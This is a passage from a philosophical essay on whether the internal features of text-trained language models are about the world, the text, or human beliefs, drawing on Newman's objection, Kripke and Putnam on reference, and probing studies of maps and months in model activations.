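Søgaard also argues that language models must capture more than how words relate to one another, because we can extract a bilingual dictionary from them without labelled pairs, which he thinks would otherwise be impossible. The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program produces strings of symbols according to fixed statistical rules, and in half of the strings we consistently replace each symbol with a new one. An alignment algorithm could work out which symbol replaced which from the patterns alone, although none of the symbols refers to anything. Successful alignment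 therefore shows that two systems share a structure, but not why they share it.

Søgaard answers Newman much as Li and colleagues did, by pointing out that a language model comes with a fixed measure of distance. But matching the model's features to things also requires a measure of distance between the things, and someone has to choose it. For colours, one could choose people's ratings or the LAB formula, and without labels those two agree on only four of the 93 colours.

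The experimenter also supplies the candidates. Schnaus and colleagues gave their algorithm ten groups of pictures and ten class names, knowing that each group matched one of the names. If they had given it the names of ten animals and pictures of ten pieces of furniture, it would still have returned the matching with the smallest mismatch. That mismatch would probably have been larger, and a researcher could compare it across many domains, but would only find the best of the domains they had thought to try. A successful search shows that one matching stands out from the other matchings of the same two sets, but the features might be about many things outside the set that the researcher chose.

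In most of these experiments, the other side of the match also came from people: their ratings, another language, or pictures they had taken and sorted. The matches therefore don't rule out that the model's structure corresponds to human perception and word use rather than to the things themselves.

The radio avoids this difficulty because it has a camera. Coloured light causes the camera's readings, so they are readings of colour before any matching begins. Structure then only has to show which word goes with which reading. A text-trained model has no such readings. Someone else can match its features with photographs or ratings, but that person has already decided what to match them with.

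## Do human descriptions single out the world, or only the text?

The people who wrote a model's training text connected their words with things long before any researcher compared the model's features with a map. This history might supply the constraint that resemblance lacks. The pseudonymous essayist Philosophy Bear (2022) relied on this history in an essay drafted in 2019, soon after GPT-2 came out. Philosophy Bear argues that the patterns among words are isomorphic to the relations among things, and that modelling is transitive, meaning that a model of a model of something is also a model of that thing. A good enough model of language would then be a model of the world.

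We can set out this inheritance argument in smaller steps:

1. What people write about things depends on how those things are related. If Lyon were in Brittany, people would write differently about it.
2. Text preserves many of these relations.
3. Training fits a language model's features to the patterns in text, so the features preserve much of the same structure.
4. So where the features match the world, the match is neither arbitrary nor accidental.

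Philosophy Bear goes further and concludes that the model is a model of the world. That conclusion needs transitivity, which holds for exact isomorphisms. If pairing cities with words preserves every relation, and pairing words with vectors does too, then so does pairing cities with vectors. But approximate matches can fade along the chain. If one set of numbers correlates with a second at *r*, and the second correlates with a third at *s*, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as

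*rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

If a model's features correlate with text at 0.9, and text correlates with the world at 0.9, then the features must correlate with the world at 0.62 or higher. If both correlations are 0.7, the minimum is −0.02, so the features may not match the world at all. Philosophy Bear concedes that only true sentences strictly mirror the world, but says most sentences are at least roughly true. We still have to measure the match between features and world directly, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for places.

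Transitivity is even less certain if "models" means "represents". A tourist's photocopy of a map of Lyon represents Lyon, but a photograph of the same map in an auction catalogue represents the map for sale. Both match the city because they match the map, but people use them for different things.

Philosophy Bear's main example is a version of GPT-2 that Scott Alexander had trained on chess games written in notation. The patterns in the notation are isomorphic to patterns in the game, so a model that learns them has learned something about chess. But the example may be too easy, because arguably any objects that people move according to the rules of chess make a game of chess. Once a model has the structure, there would then be nothing left to single out, which is also true of the word "and" but not of a city like Lyon.

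### What the human step adds

The human step explains why the match exists. By Newman's theorem, the circle of month vectors also matches a twelve-person jury under some relation. But reseating the jury would not change the model, whereas if the calendar had ten months, people would have written different text and the model's features would have been different. The history of the text therefore rules out every domain that did not affect what people wrote, which is nearly every domain that Newman's theorem allows.

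Even without a theory of natural relations, what people write also favours some relations over others. People write about which towns are close together and which colours look alike. They rarely discuss whether the names of two things come from different alphabets, a contrived relation Newman used to answer his critics. Nobody had written about how close two vectors would be in a model that did not yet exist. A relation can be reflected in the model's features only if someone had a reason to mention it or something that depends on it.

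Those reasons reflect where people live and what they can see. Karkada and colleagues point out that "ski" appears with December more often than with August. That is true of most English text, but in New Zealand people ski in August. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) explains why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. A sphere can record each object's direction from Earth, but not its distance. Directions from Earth are real relations, but an astronomer elsewhere in the galaxy would have had no reason to write about them.

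### The side-effect explanation

Whatever structure a text-trained model inherits from the world has to pass through the text. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes part of this exact. If the features *F* depend on the world *W* only through the text *T*, then

*I*(*F*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *T*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. So the features carry at least as much information about the text as about the world.

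This result is about information, and it doesn't prevent features from resembling the world more closely than any simple count of words does. If a thousand writers misjudge a distance in different ways, the average of their estimates may be close to the truth. A network could learn that average, but the average is also a fact about the text.

Williams describes two alternatives to the claim that a model's features represent a domain they match. The first is that the match is a coincidence. For example, the distances between points in a frog's neural activation space might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies. The second is that the match is a side effect of the features matching word statistics, as in Williams's example of colour words.

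The inheritance argument rules out coincidence as the reason a model's features match the world, but the match could still be a side effect of the features matching the text. That explanation needs only the argument's own premises, that the text matches the world and that the features match the text. Williams would decide by asking which match the model exploits. The answer depends on how the model works, not on where its structure came from.

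Human beliefs are also a rival target, because people know roughly where cities such as Memphis and Nashville are. Features that match the real map will also match most people's idea of it. But not all structure reaches the text through someone's belief about it. A reporter who mentions both cities in the same article may be writing about music or floods, without thinking about the distance between them.

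Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent text. He treats a model as a tool for drawing inferences, like a map, and holds that norms of appropriate use determine what such a tool represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist uses it in Brussels by mistake. Developers filter a language model's training text, partly by its similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then tune the model towards answers that people rate highly. Ruyant concludes that each model represents a class of appropriate texts, roughly those that would meet its developers' standards. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, and the model helps the user imagine how the conversation would go.

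Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that language models represent the world directly, and allows that they are debatable. The first is that many tokens are only fragments of words (some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired"), which don't stand for parts of things. But the letters of "Lyon" don't stand for parts of Lyon either, and a network can combine several tokens into a single feature for the city. The second is that the models learned from texts and not from data about the world. This is a better reason, but on its own it would also imply that someone who has only read about Lyon has beliefs only about books. The third is that the makers call them models of language. That name may describe the purpose of the whole system, but it doesn't settle what a feature inside it is about.

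The class of appropriate texts also depends partly on the world. Ruyant includes factual constraints among the makers' standards. If "Canberra" is an appropriate answer to a question about Australia's capital because it is the true answer, we can't say which texts belong to the class without mentioning Australia.

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, discuss a narrower rival, Veres's 2022 proposal to call these systems "corpus models" because they take on the biases of their training text. Ladyman and Nefdt agree that the systems are good models of that text, but add that they also predict text from outside it, and that the structure of a corpus can't be wholly independent of the structure of the language. We could likewise say that the structure of a language isn't wholly independent of the world. Each of these points is right, but each adds a candidate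 for what the features represent without ruling any out.

### How much structure do word statistics carry?

The side-effect explanation is most convincing where simple word statistics already contain the structure that researchers find in the features. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, looked for a map in such statistics. They took 50 large American cities and samples of articles from three newspapers, published between 1994 and 1996:

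1. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph.
2. They compressed each word's long list of counts into 300 numbers, which makes words similar if they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear together.
3. They measured the cosine between the lists for every two cities.
4. They used multidimensional scaling, which lays items out on a flat sheet so that similar ones are close together.

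The resulting layouts correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These are poor maps, but the method used no information about where anything is. Newspaper articles often open with the name of a city and its state, which might have raised the correlations. So Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the cities' names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got a correlation of 0.32.

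Text can also encode the layout of a fictional place. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) finds that *The Lord of the Rings* does this for Middle-earth. A model that learned this layout would have inherited it from a human description, just as it inherits the layout of France, but there would be no real place for its features to be about.

It is less clear which statistics are needed. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional methods recover a map only if the names of the cities occur together directly, although a newer method manages without this. Yet the circle of months survives when Karkada and colleagues delete every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this with a small mathematical model of seasonal words. Suppose that each seasonal word *i* is most common at some time of year *t*<sub>i</sub>, and that its probability at time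 *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)(1 + *g*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>))

where *g* is a bump that is highest at 0 and averages zero over the year. Suppose also that, at any given time of year, words occur independently of each other. To find how often words *i* and *j* occur together, we multiply their two probabilities and average over the year. The terms that contain only one *g* average zero and disappear, which leaves

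*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)(1 + *K*(*t*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>j</sub>))

where *K*(Δ) is the average of *g*(*u*)*g*(*u* + Δ) over the year. The association between two words then depends only on the interval between their seasons, which is the symmetry that produces the circle. Because "beach" and "hurricane" follow the same rule as "July", deleting the months' associations with each other removes only 144 entries from a table of 625 million. A handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" don't help.

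This is a simple case of the inheritance argument, with the time of year as the common cause. But *t* is only a number in the equations, and could equally represent the season on an imaginary planet.

Karkada and colleagues derive other familiar shapes in the same way. If the association between two years depends only on the time between them, the vectors for years lie along an open, rippled curve. The same assumption, applied to distance, yields smooth waves across a map of the American states. Karkada and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can read coordinates from such vectors. In an idealised case, the probe's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map, where *r* is the number of waves the probe can use. Storan and colleagues extend the proof from shifts along a line or circle to other symmetries, such as the rotations of a sphere.

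Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far simple associations go on Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures. Barenholtz replaced the language model's activations with static vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. One set averaged the vectors of the words in a name. Another had a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so that people or places with the same name didn't get mixed up. The table compares them with two language models on the same held-out items:

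| Vectors | *R*², latitude and longitude | Median error, places | *R*², year of death | Median error, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, average of words (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static, one per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

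The static vectors for articles do about as well as one of the language models on *R*², although both models are much more precise about the typical place. Barenholtz also measured how well the shortcut that worried Gurnee and Tegmark could do. Guessing the average position of a place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models scored. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

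Some of the words that indicate a place's position have nothing to do with location. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places are closer to the names of American universities. Nobody uses these spellings to describe longitude, so human writing contains this structure without anyone having meant to put it there.

One of Barenholtz's results points the other way. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The probe still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the remaining structure shared with the static vectors lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model has some finer geography that these simple associations don't explain. It may come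 from richer associations, as Barenholtz allows, or from something more like a map, and much larger models may have more of it. But associations between words are enough to explain the coarse layout.

### Where text, belief and world disagree

We can separate the candidates only where they differ. Williams suggests looking at capitals. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Current language models correctly give Canberra and Abuja as the capitals. That counts against the crudest textual target, which is how often words occur together. It doesn't count against a target that includes what sentences state, since many sentences state that Canberra is the capital. It also doesn't favour the world over human beliefs, because people who write about capitals usually get them right.

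One result from the newspaper maps supports the view that descriptions single out only the text. The three newspapers described the same country, but their maps were wrong in different places. The *Los Angeles Times* map had the largest errors for the West, while the maps from the two New York papers did worse in the Northeast and Midwest. Each map was less accurate for the region where its newspaper was published, perhaps because papers mention nearby cities for so many reasons other than location. A model that learned from only one of these papers would presumably inherit its distortions.

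Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the 50 cities on a blank sheet and guess their populations. The population guesses correlated at 0.51 with the census, but at between 0.67 and 0.69 with how often each newspaper mentioned the cities. For instance, Boston had about 574,000 inhabitants in the study's figures and San Antonio about 936,000, but on average the students guessed 1.67 million for Boston and 800,000 for San Antonio. The *New York Times* sample mentioned Boston 1,679 times and San Antonio 127 times.

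Some students may have been thinking of metropolitan areas, which would make errors like these look worse than they are. But people plausibly judge a city's size partly by how often they hear of it. If so, a feature that tracked how often a city is mentioned would fit text and belief better than the world. It would not help us choose between text and belief, because the text helped produce the belief.

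For the cities' locations, the result is a draw. When latitude and longitude are compared separately, the newspaper maps agreed better with the students' maps than with the real one in five of six comparisons. When both coordinates are compared together, one newspaper's map agreed better with the students' maps, one with the real map, and the third equally well with both.

Shared misconceptions should be a cleaner test. Louwerse and Zwaan recall an experiment from 1978 in which people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, California. Reno is further west, but Nevada as a whole lies east of California, and people seem to reason from the state to the city. If a language model's features put Reno east of San Diego, they would match this misconception better than the world. However, word associations could produce the same mistake by placing "Reno" with other words to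 do with Nevada. This is quite likely, because Barenholtz's probes mostly recovered the country and did poorly within it. So the test could show whether the features match the world, but if they don't, it couldn't show whether the mistake came from people's misconception or from word associations.

To separate text from human concepts, we need something that people know but seldom put into words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by four language models. Seven rating scales covered properties such as how arousing or easy to imagine a thing is. Six covered the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4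 and Gemini had also learned from images.

For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The two text-trained models showed no shortfall in six of 14 comparisons on the first seven scales, but they fell short in all 22 comparisons on the scales for the senses and action. The models also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision.

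This favours text over human concepts, since the models lack structure that people's concepts have and that text seems to convey poorly. But the ratings are a model's answers to questions, and its features may contain more than those answers show. We would also expect an incomplete match if the features represented human concepts imperfectly. Where language does convey the structure, the match can be good. Qiu (2025) reports that concepts learned from predicting language alone agree with human judgements and with patterns of brain activity.

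These ratings measure people's experience, so none of them tests the world as a target. For example, a chemist couldn't learn what a flower gives off from a rating of how much people experience it by smelling it, and would need a different measurement.

### Do the describers have more than structure?

The inheritance argument starts from what people write about things such as Lyon. It therefore assumes that the writers' words and thoughts are already about Lyon, and we can ask what makes them about Lyon.

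Suppose a writer's concepts had nothing but structure. The concept of Lyon would be a point in a network of concepts. That network would match France under some relation, but by Newman's theorem it would also match any other collection with enough members. Newman's objection would apply to the writer as it did to Russell. Learning about Lyon from a teacher wouldn't help, because the teacher's concepts would have only structure too. However far we extended the chain of describers, we would never reach anyone whose concept was about Lyon rather than something else with the same structure.

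Accepting this would mean that language models are no worse off than people, but also that nobody has ever had a thought about Lyon in particular. It is more reasonable to conclude that the people who describe Lyon have more than structure. Some are anchored to the city by having walked around it, others by having met people who live there or read letters from them. Russell suggested something similar when he told Newman that we perceive one of the relations that order the physical world.

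A writer can describe an anchor, for example by writing "I am standing on a bridge in Lyon, looking at the Rhône," but describing it does not pass it on as structure. The sentence adds relations that the features have to fit, so it may exclude some rival targets. However, it is still more text, and whatever else has the structure of the text can have the structure of this sentence too. Putnam made the same point against philosophers who hoped to settle what a theory refers to by adding an account of how words are causally connected with things. We would have to interpret the words of that account as well.

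The findings of Xu and colleagues suggest that much of what people get from their senses doesn't make it into text, but that limitation is separate from whether descriptions single out the world. A text-trained model that matched every human rating of smell and movement would have inherited the whole pattern of the ratings, but unlike the people who gave them, it would still never have been near a flower.

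Xu and colleagues also mention studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Someone blind from birth learns about red mostly from what others say, yet we still take their word "red" to stand for the colour. Unlike a text-trained model, blind people can talk with sighted people and handle the things those people call red. But the pattern of similarities among colours, which might be all they know about red itself, can't tie their word to it. If anything does, it is their connection with speakers who have seen red. A text-trained model's features also have a causal history that leads back, through the text, to people who had seen red or been to Lyon. That history could anchor the features even though the text can't pass it on as structure.

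## Can the reference of human words fix what the features are about?

A text-trained model computes its vector for Lyon from the word "Lyon", which people already use for the city. The structure the model inherits therefore comes with labels, so nobody has to work out from distances alone which vector goes with which city. If the word's reference carries over to the vector, the vector is about Lyon whatever else it resembles, and Newman's objection doesn't apply. To judge whether the reference carries over, we need to know what makes the word refer to Lyon.

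### How a name reaches its bearer

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, attributes to Frege and Russell the older view that a speaker refers to a thing by knowing something true of that thing alone. The idea that features are about whatever they match best is similar, because it also makes reference depend on fit.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attacked the older view in the 1970s. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts one of Kripke's cases. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, in which Peano is credited with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so the only thing Luke has read about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But if Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

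Kripke proposed that names reach us through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and those people pass it on. Someone at the far end can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, and without remembering where they first heard of him. Kripke added the condition that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

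Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. People there speak what sounds like English and call the liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knows what these liquids are made of, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call water. Their words still refer to different liquids, because each community has always used "water" for the liquid around it. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with "beech", and is wrong if they call an elm a beech.

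If reference works this way, a feature can be about something other than what it most resembles. Suppose the guidebooks in a model's training data describe two villages under each other's names, while the villagers use the names correctly. The model's features for each name then match the other village. If features are about whatever they match best, the model is right about both villages and only has their names swapped. But if features take their reference from the names, the model is wrong about both villages, as Luke is wrong about Peano. We would say the same of a person who had read only those guidebooks.

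### Can a language model join the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message with a trail of ants in the sand that happens to spell out the same sentence. The trail isn't about Peano, because nothing connects it with him. A language model receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. But unlike the ants' trail, the strings in its training data have a history that connects them with Peano. People wrote "Peano" because of a chain that leads back to him, and the model gets the name from them. Neither Luke nor the model has access to this history.

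Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether the model belongs to the community that passes the name on. The main difficulty is Kripke's condition that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. They reject demanding versions of this condition, because children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. But they leave open whether a model could have even a minimal, implicit intention of this kind.

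Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but argues that they can still refer. The argument depends largely on how we read Kripke's condition, which may require a speaker to intend to use the name as others do, or only not to intend to use it differently. The owner of the aardvark fails the condition on either reading. A model without intentions meets it only on the weaker reading. Koch concludes that names in a model's output refer to the same things as names in ours, and extends the argument to many other words.

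Several philosophers disagree. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* holds that any expression has many possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which is right, and that language models lack such attitudes. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to the causal chains of human use, but argues that its outputs can still get meaning and truth-values from the intentions behind its design. Green's reply to Koch, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), calls the appeal to causal chains needlessly controversial and prefers an approach inspired by J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch defends the appeal to causal chains in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

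The weaker reading of Kripke's condition makes reference very easy, since even a photocopier meets the condition by having no contrary intentions. This seems right for photocopiers, because a photocopied "Lyon" does refer to Lyon. But we can learn almost nothing about what goes on inside the machine from the fact that its words refer in this way.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is through text on a screen. They expect most people to accept that if Izzy learned to write sensible messages, his "Peano" would refer to Peano. The case suggests that reference doesn't require any sensory contact with the world. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a person who can want to leave the chamber and can presumably intend to use words as others do.

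### Two planets, one corpus

We can sharpen Putnam's case by training a model on each planet. Suppose that Earth and Twin Earth produced exactly the same text before anyone knew what "water" was made of, and that engineers on both planets later use this text as their corpus *C*. Both teams run the same training program *T* from the same random starting weights *s*, on computers that do arithmetic in the same way. The trained weights are then *T*(*C*, *s*) on both planets, so the two models are identical. Every probe and similarity score gives the same result for both.

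If what a feature is about depended only on the model's structure, the "water" feature would be about the same thing in both models. So if it is about H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, the difference must come from the history of the text.

Saying that each model's features are about whatever they match best on its own planet gives the intended result, but it relies on an anchor as well as structure, because which planet counts as a model's own depends on where the model or its text came from. Adding more text to both corpora, such as the chemists' reports, wouldn't help either if Twin Earth has its own substances that people there call "hydrogen" and "oxygen" and that combine in the same pattern.

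We could also deny that the features differ. Everything the models have learned about water, such as that it quenches thirst and freezes in winter, is true of both liquids, so perhaps both features are about any liquid of that sort. But then the word "water" in the Earth model's output and the feature behind it are about different things, because the word refers only to H<sub>2</sub>O while the feature also covers XYZ.

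Small changes to the history can make the answer less clear. If someone takes the Earth model to Twin Earth, its word "water" presumably still refers to H<sub>2</sub>O at first, as it would in a book from Earth, although its new users will misunderstand it. If engineers train one model on text from both planets, the history leads back to both liquids and doesn't single out either one. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models draw on many speech communities and that this may make the reference of their words indeterminate, but they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

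Real corpora are usually easier. British and American writers use "robin" for different birds, but they also describe the birds differently, so the surrounding words often show which one a writer meant.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that a causal chain alone is not enough to explain reference, partly because it leaves out this role of context. A chain may connect "Paris" with a city, but it doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. In Rhee's view, an expression refers through a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and corrections that leads speakers to the same thing. Human writing contains traces of these profiles, and training turns the traces into numerical relations among vectors. Rhee thinks models may therefore have a derivative kind of reference, whose source is still human practice.

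In Rhee's account, resemblance helps to fix reference. The history of the word "Paris" supplies a few candidates, and the structure around the word helps to select one. Newman's objection doesn't threaten this use of structure, because the structure only has to distinguish between the candidates that history supplies. Resemblance also matters to accuracy. If a feature is about Lyon because of the word's history, comparing the feature with a map can show whether the model has placed Lyon correctly.

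### Putnam's shuffle

Putnam later raised a problem for every account of reference, including those that rely on causal chains. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he argued that we can reassign what all our words refer to without changing which sentences are true. He did this by shuffling a single collection, the things in the world, whereas Newman built a relation to make one collection fit the structure of another. Let π be any shuffle, which takes each thing *x* to a thing π(*x*), never takes two things to the same one, and leaves nothing out.

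1. If a name used to stand for *x*, let it now stand for π(*x*).
2. If a relation word used to hold between *x* and *y*, let it now hold between π(*x*) and π(*y*), and between no other pairs.
3. Take a simple sentence which states that *a* stands in relation *R* to *b*. On the new interpretation, it is true exactly when the new relation holds between π(*a*) and π(*b*). By step 2, that is exactly when the old relation held between *a* and *b*, so the sentence is true on both interpretations or on neither.
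4. The truth of sentences with "not", "and", "some" or "every" depends only on which simpler statements are true of which things. The shuffle moves the things but preserves this pattern, so these sentences don't change their truth-values either.

For example, let π swap Marseille and Lille and leave everything else fixed. "Marseille" now stands for Lille, and "Lille" stands for Marseille. The sentence "Lyon is nearer to Marseille than to Lille" would be false if "nearer" kept its ordinary meaning. But "nearer" now stands for a contrived relation, which holds among three places whenever the ordinary relation holds after we swap the two cities back. So the sentence is still true.

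Only 24 ways of matching the circle of points with the months fit perfectly, because the meaning of "next to" stays fixed. If that meaning could change with the matching, as the meaning of "nearer" does here, every matching would fit.

An obvious reply is that reference requires more than an assignment that makes our sentences true. "Marseille" refers to Marseille because that city, not Lille, figures in the history of the name. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". An account of causal chains adds more sentences to what we believe, and the shuffle reinterprets their words too. "Marseille gave rise to our use of the word 'Marseille'" is still true after the shuffle, because "gave rise to" now stands for a contrived relation that holds between Lille and our use of the word.

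David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), replied that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. Someone who says that reference depends on causal history means that the causal connection itself must hold between the word and the thing, not that a correct interpretation must make the sentence "reference depends on causal history" true. The shuffled interpretation makes that sentence true but doesn't meet the requirement, because Lille did not give rise to our use of "Marseille". The requirement can rule out an interpretation even if nobody has ever stated the requirement.

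Both arguments apply to text that describes what its words refer to, such as dictionary entries, histories of place names and essays on Kripke. These descriptions only add structure to a model's features, and Putnam's shuffle preserves that structure too. But if Lewis is right, the model doesn't need them. We could delete every statement about what "Lyon" refers to, and the remaining uses of the word would still come from people connected to the city.

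Lewis's reply shows that a causal requirement could defeat the shuffle, but not that reference is a causal relation. The word "Marseille" also stands in a contrived relation to Lille, and we need a reason why that relation isn't reference. Lewis appealed to natural relations. Champagne (2012), in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, suggests asking which structure came first. Newman's alternative structures are parasitic, because someone constructs them from a structure we already have. They lack the original's "world-involving pedigree", so Champagne thinks we should prefer the original if other things are equal.

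People were comparing distances before anyone thought of the shuffled relation. That order matters because we can't tell from the definitions alone which relation is derivative. We could also start with the shuffled relation and define ordinary nearness by undoing the shuffle.

Champagne's test is about which structure we should accept, not about reference. If we applied it to a model's features, it would exclude relations that someone invented to fit those features, but not human beliefs or the statistics of text, because both existed before the model.

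### Does stored text keep its reference?

All of this assumes that the words in a corpus still refer once written down. Landgrebe and Smith (2024) deny this in *Why machines do not understand*. They hold that sentences mean something because people intend something by them, and that a written sentence loses its immediate connection with those intentions. It becomes a sequence of inert symbols whose arrangement preserves only a trace of what the writer meant. A human reader can restore the meaning by interpreting the sentence, but a model only computes probabilities over symbols.

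Landgrebe and Smith are right that the symbols don't contain the connection, but something can have a historical connection without containing it. A letter about Lyon in a locked archive is still about Lyon, because of who wrote it and why. Landgrebe and Smith also mention that language models sometimes give incorrect birth dates. A birth date can be incorrect only if it is given for a particular person. They could reply that the reader's interpretation supplies the person, but a reader who has never heard of the person can look up the name and discover that the date is wrong. This suggests that the name's history, not the reader's interpretation, determines whose birth date it is.

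*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the loss to training, which compresses a huge corpus into a model's weights. Compression preserves statistical patterns that recur across the corpus but, in Kelly's view, not the relations that tie a particular statement to its evidence. A model can therefore produce text that appears to point to a source but no longer does.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether to believe a model's output, but it needn't affect reference. Kripke's speaker has also forgotten where the name came from, yet still refers to Feynman. Compression may do more harm to reference when several people have the same name. If a model merges what it learned from articles about two scientists called John Smith, its next sentence about "John Smith" may trace back to both of them, and there may be no fact about which one it concerns.

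### From words to features

Even if every word in a model's output refers to something, the model's features may not. For example, a pattern of electric charge inside a photocopier causes the word "Lyon" to appear on the copy. The word refers to Lyon, but the charge represents at most the shape of some marks on paper. Mandelkern and Linzen argue about the words that models produce, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Koch also limits the argument to what the words refer to.

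Unlike that charge, a language model's features have a rich structure, and the model writes new sentences instead of reproducing old ones, but it is still unclear what the features inherit. The vector that a model computes from "Lyon" has to help it predict text, so it may carry information about the word, such as which words tend to follow it, as well as about the city. The vector's causal chain leads back through the word, the beliefs of the people who wrote it, and the city, and these include the rival targets that resemblance could not exclude. Human practice settles which of its causes the word stands for, because people use "Lyon" to talk about the city and not about their beliefs, but nobody uses the vector to talk about anything.

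Coelho Mollo and Millière deal with internal states directly. In the version of their paper published in February 2026, they set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in the right causal-informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information.

Tree rings meet only the first condition, since they carry information about rainfall without having the function of doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can carry information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. They compare this with how most people come to think about enriched uranium, which is only through what others have said or written. They acknowledge that people depend on others for only some of their knowledge of the world, whereas a text-trained model depends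 on them for all of it.

The second condition draws on the idea of function in biology. The function of hearts is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and that is why hearts still exist. For language models, training takes the place of evolution. Developers often fine-tune a model to give accurate answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of the model's states persist through this process because they carry information about the world that helps it answer correctly. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps with prediction.

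This account can distinguish a trained model from a copy produced by chance. If a random-number generator happened to produce the same weights, the network would have the same structure and give the same answers. But its states would represent nothing, like the ants' trail, because no training would have selected them for carrying information about anything. The account also allows a feature to be about the world when there is no word whose reference it could borrow. But it depends heavily on the second condition, because the first holds for the text and people's beliefs as well as for the city. If training selects a feature only for what it reveals about the next word, the feature's function may have nothing to do with Lyon.

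Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this kind of theory gets its plausibility from animals. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so evolution selects frogs for catching flies. Developers select language models for producing adequate language, and any connection with the world comes from the people who rate their answers. Cojocariu regards the models' causal link to the world as ancestral, unlike a frog's contact with a fly. A cat following a mouse is connected with the mouse without words, and a child who learns the word "cat" has already encountered cats. On this view, language works together with such a connection but cannot create it.

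People who learn about uranium from books have handled other metals and stones, and no text-trained model has. To conclude from this that the model's features can't be about uranium, we would also need a reason to think that borrowed reference requires some direct contact of one's own. Izzy's case suggests that it doesn't, at least for words.

Cojocariu also concludes that no test in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. The two-planet case supports a broader claim, because the two models would give the same answers in any test even though their words refer to different liquids. That follows from any theory on which reference depends on history. It also applies to people on the two planets, so it is no special reason to doubt that language models refer.

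Some features have no corresponding word whose reference they could inherit. Karkada and colleagues found fast waves in month vectors, including one that repeats every four months and so gives January, May and September the same value. English has no everyday word for that group. A label supplied by a researcher may also fit badly. Barenholtz found that British spellings help to indicate how far east a place is, so a direction that someone calls "longitude" may partly track spelling. The researcher chose the label because they were looking for longitude, and choosing it doesn't make the direction represent longitude.

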